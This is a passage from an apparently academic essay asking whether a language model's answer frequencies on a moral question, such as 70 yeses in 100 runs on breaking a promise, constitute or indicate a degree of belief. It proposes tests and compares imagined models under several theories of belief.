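| The frequency is stable | Reword the question, or add a remark about the weather | 70 yeses in 100 become 50 | Herrmann and Levinstein on coherence |
| It responds to reasons | Say that the friend has found three other helpers | The count stays the same, or an irrelevant sentence moves it as much | Functionalism, with the moral test added |
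| It fits related claims | Ask whether breaking the promise is permissible, and whether it is both wrong and a reason to apologise | "Wrong" and "permissible" get 130 yeses between them, or the double claim gets more yeses than "wrong" alone | Herrmann and Levinstein; Matta and colleagues |
| It predicts caution | Say that a hospital will adopt the advice, and let the model hedge or ask questions | The model is just as cautious about acts that it calls wrong in every run | Schwitzgebel on hedging; Yamin and colleagues on action; the moral test added |
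| It agrees with stated confidence | Ask for a percentage in separate runs | The stated figures cluster around 95, or are the same for every act | Keeling and Street; Smolin and Wilder |
| One state explains the rest | Predict each kind of response from the others, across many moral topics | The frequency predicts none of the other responses | Smolin and Wilder; Herrmann and Levinstein on use and uniformity |

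The first two conditions are in tension, since a model could be stable simply because nothing changes its answers. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of their commitments. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted in all five domains tested. If the count measures a moral credence, it should stay near 70 when the user just repeats "you're wrong" five times, but fall when the user gives a good argument for helping strangers.

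A failure of the third condition can have two causes. Matta and colleagues explain that when confidence estimates break the probability rules, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the estimates don't reflect them. The first condition can help tell these apart. If the frequencies agree across paraphrases but those for "wrong" and "permissible" add up to 130, the beliefs are probably incoherent. If the frequencies also differ across paraphrases, they may simply be a bad measure of belief.

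Matta and colleagues found many such failures on factual questions that take two steps, such as "Where was the director of *Fight Club* born?" Telling the model that Fincher directed the film leaves only the second step, so its confidence shouldn't fall, but in 31 per cent of cases it did. As with their paraphrase test, chance must account for some of these failures.

Measuring stated confidence also takes repeated runs, because any single figure is a random draw. If most of 100 replies were between 93 and 97 per cent, Keeling and Street think we could more plausibly infer a confidence of about 95 per cent. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found only weak agreement between the confidence models expressed in words and internal signals of confidence, across 10 tasks and 30 models. If a model gives its confidence as 90 per cent but answers yes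 in 70 of 100 runs, we can't tell from the mismatch alone which figure is wrong.

### One state behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder used three subjects: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per subject, they gave a model 16 prompts at a temperature of 1. One asked for a probability, two asked for a rating, and 13 asked for a decision. They assumed that each case had one hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that the model's decisions depended on it as follows:

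log odds of yes = α + β × log odds of z

Here α is a general leaning towards yes or no, and β measures how sharply the decision depends on z. For highly capable models, z inferred from one group of answers correctly ordered the answers in the other group roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement.

Some of the prompts stated the same decision problem in different ways. One told the model to act if the probability was above one in three. Another said a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and another offered a bet that won two points or lost one. Someone who maximises expected value would act above the same probability in all three. The strongest models nearly did, while weaker ones often took the bet only at a higher probability.

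An experimenter could adapt the threshold prompt and the cost prompt to morality. The first would tell the model to answer "wrong" only if the act is at least 60 per cent likely to be wrong, and then only if it is at least 80 per cent likely. A model with a credence of 0.7 should say "wrong" at the 60 per cent threshold but not at the 80 per cent one, in nearly every run. The second prompt would assign penalty points to the two kinds of mistake. If the penalty is one point for excusing a wrong act and four for condemning an innocent one, the threshold is again 80 per cent, so the answers should match those the first prompt gets at that threshold. Because the prompt sets the penalties, the model doesn't have to judge how bad each mistake is.

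### Three models that all answer 70/30

Suppose three imaginary models each answer yes to the promise question in 70 of 100 runs.

The *unsure model* leans towards "wrong" in every run without being convinced. When it must answer yes or no and nobody gives it a rule for choosing, it gives each answer with a frequency proportional to its confidence in that answer.

The *randomiser* is certain that breaking the promise is wrong, but its post-training rewarded it for giving a minority answer in 30 per cent of runs on any contested question.

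The *first-option model* slightly favours whichever answer the prompt names first, and at its temperature setting this bias produces a 70/30 split. The original prompt uses the wording "yes or no", so the split favours "yes".

The imagined results below show how the tests would tell them apart:

| Test | Unsure model | Randomiser | First-option model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeses when the prompt says "no or yes" | 70 | 70 | 30 |
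| Yeses after the friend finds other helpers | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| "Wrong" if at least 60 per cent likely | 100 | 100 | Depends on the order of the options |
| "Wrong" if at least 80 per cent likely | 0 | 100 | Depends on the order of the options |
| Typical stated confidence | 70 per cent | 99 per cent | Changes with the wording |
| Questions before advising the hospital | Many | Few | No more than on other topics |

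The randomiser passes the stability test and would also pass part of the related-claims test, since its answers to "Is it permissible?" could split 30/70. Yamin and colleagues describe an even simpler agent, which acts at random and reports a random probability. It passes their sufficiency test because we can learn nothing about the patient from its action. It fails only when they check whether the reported probability guides the action.

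The main theories of belief would classify the three models as follows:

| View | Unsure model | Randomiser | First-option model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 0.7, because its choices switch there | Close to 1 | No stable credence |
| Interpretationist | 0.7, with some noise in its answers | Close to 1, with an aim of varying its answers | No credence, because a habit explains the answers better |
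| Schwitzgebel | Close to the stereotype for being 70 per cent sure | Believes that it is wrong | No belief either way |
| Functionalist | 0.7, if one state has the right causes and effects | Close to 1 | No credence |
| Sampling | 0.7, if each answer reports one sample | Not 0.7, because chance enters after the judgment | No credence, because evidence doesn't change the split |

None of the five views treats 70 as the credence of the randomiser or the first-option model. Schwitzgebel could excuse the randomiser's "no" answers as he excuses the stingy Joe's silence about his beer. He would also qualify any claim that a model without experiences has beliefs.

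The disagreements concern the unsure model. A strict betting theorist may deny that it has a credence if it has no preferences of its own and only follows stipulated payoffs. On the sampling view, its credence depends on how many samples go into each answer. A functionalist could deny that it has a credence if separate mechanisms produced its hedges, percentages and verdicts, and these only happened to agree. Schwitzgebel would still ascribe one. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) contrasts his view with "deep" accounts, which identify a belief with whatever causes the pattern.

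The theories diverge further if each run ends in a confident answer but the answers differ between runs. Suppose a fourth model reasons to a firm yes in 70 runs and a firm no in 30. A sampling theorist could still give it a credence of 0.7, if the reasoning in every run draws on the same internal model of such cases. Schwitzgebel would probably say that it is in between believing and not believing. An interpretationist who treats each run as a separate agent would say that 70 agents believe the claim and 30 disbelieve it.

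Real models seem to show both kinds of doubt. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five reasoning passages about the same case, then sampled several probabilities after each passage. Typically, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from which passage the model had written, and the rest arose after the reasoning was fixed.

### Is the frequency a credence or a sign of one?

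A frequency would *constitute* a credence if being 70 per cent confident consisted in answering yes 70 per cent of the time. It would *indicate* a credence if the confidence were something else that helps to produce the frequency, as a cough can indicate an infection.

The case that answer frequencies constitute degrees of belief is weak on all five views. Sampling theory comes closest to supporting it, but it identifies the credence with the sampling propensity, not the resulting answers. On Schwitzgebel's view, a disposition to answer could be one part of a credence, but hedging is a much more central sign of being 70 per cent sure than giving an unqualified yes seven times in ten. Meeting the six conditions would therefore show that the model has a degree of belief and that the frequency is evidence of it rather than the belief itself.

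The quality of the evidence depends on α and β. If α is 0 and β is 1, the frequency equals the credence. If β is 3 instead, a model with a credence of 0.7 says yes 93 per cent of the time, and a frequency of 70 per cent indicates a credence of only 0.57. An experimenter could estimate α and β from many moral questions, using the model's stated probabilities to fix the scale, and then convert the frequency on the promise question into a credence.

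Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models' decisions come closer to following a sharp threshold, which means a higher β. If the same is true of plain moral verdicts, the models with the most belief-like behaviour will also have the answer frequencies that differ most from their credences. A 70/30 split in such a model would suggest a credence only slightly above one half, or a credence that changes from run to run.

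One objection is that this makes the frequency redundant. If a model hedged, followed the thresholds and stated its confidence like someone who is 70 per cent sure, it would have a credence of about 0.7 even if it answered yes in all 100 runs. The objection is right about what a credence is. It also has some force as practical advice, since Smolin and Wilder found that, at least in the best models, asking once for a probability achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive success they got from all the other answers.

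But stated figures can be wrong too, so a second measure is useful. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, confidence calculated from word probabilities and confidence stated in words each helped to predict when a model would decline to answer. Both captured only part of the information that the researchers could decode from the model's internal activity. They conclude that the internal state has several dimensions. This conclusion is in tension with Smolin and Wilder's success with a single number, though the two groups used different tasks. The sixth condition should therefore require one state to explain most of the pattern rather than all of it.

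### Could an imitator pass?

Language models learn from the writing of people who are often unsure. A model could have learned from them to hedge, ask questions and say "about 70 per cent" without being unsure itself.

Tests that need more than the right tone make mere imitation less likely. Few people write about how they would judge a promise under an 80 per cent threshold and then under a four-to-one penalty, so a model has little to copy. Smolin and Wilder estimated their equation from two subject areas and two ways of stating the decision, then predicted decisions in a third subject area stated in a third way. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* uses choices between options that differ by degrees on several attributes to investigate whether models merely imitate reasons. For the promise question, an experimenter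 could similarly vary the friend's need and the stranger's trouble over five levels each, giving 25 combinations. An imitator would have to track how sure the person it imitates should be in each combination, and the state that tracked this would function in many ways like a credence.

Schwitzgebel would go further. He imagines that we coin the word "schmelief" for beings that act, feel and reason as believers do but have a different internal structure. We would soon want a word for what believers and schmelievers share, and he thinks "belief" should have meant this all along. On this view, a system that imitates a believer thoroughly enough does believe, except insofar as it lacks the relevant experience.

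This reply has limits. An actor can perfectly play a woman who has doubts about promises while having none himself, and we can find this out by talking to him after the show. We can test a model in a similar way by changing its role. If the doubt disappears when the prompt no longer asks for a thoughtful adviser, it belongs at most to the adviser character.

Researchers with access to the network can also change its internal activity directly. The study of confidence and abstention compared the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. Adding the average difference to the model's activity made it abstain less often, and subtracting it made it abstain more. A moral version would find the difference between cases the model answers with high and low confidence, then add it during the promise question. If the answer frequency, stated confidence and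 advice all shifted together, that would be good evidence of one underlying state. If only words like "perhaps" disappeared, the model had probably just learned to sound doubtful.

None of this will satisfy someone who thinks belief requires consciousness. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Would people pass?

People fail some of these tests. Their answers vary with the wording, and the probabilities they state often break the rules of probability. In Jessica's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, an audience objects to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that people's beliefs also depend on how researchers ask about them and don't always explain what people decide.

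So the conditions can't be all-or-nothing. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models and recommends measuring how far they depart from it. Schwitzgebel likewise warns against too strict a standard, since real believers are far from consistent.

A graded standard must still be possible to fail, and one option is to compare the effects of relevant and irrelevant changes. If news that the friend has other helpers moves the count by 20 points and a paraphrase moves it by 3, the frequency depends mostly on the moral question. If both move it by 10, it depends just as much on the wording. Some failures are also worse than others. A person whose rates of answering yes to "wrong" and "permissible" add up to 110% is only slightly inconsistent, but someone whose verdict never responded to any fact about the friend or the stranger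 would not seem to be unsure about the promise at all.

### A range instead of a number

The tests might also disagree modestly. A model could switch its answer at a threshold of 62 per cent, say yes in 70 per cent of runs, and usually state a confidence of 75 per cent. If no measure is clearly better, the evidence supports a credence between 0.62 and 0.75. The model may have no more exact credence than that, just as there may be no exact price at which Sally stops buying tickets for rain.

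For some models even a range may be too precise. Smolin and Wilder think that weaker models can have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. Such a model's answers rise and fall together from case to case, but the same hidden state leads to different thresholds depending on whether the prompt describes a bet or a cost. The answers still give an order, which is all that comparative confidence requires. The model could be more confident that breaking the promise is wrong than that telling a white lie is, without having a numerical credence in either claim.
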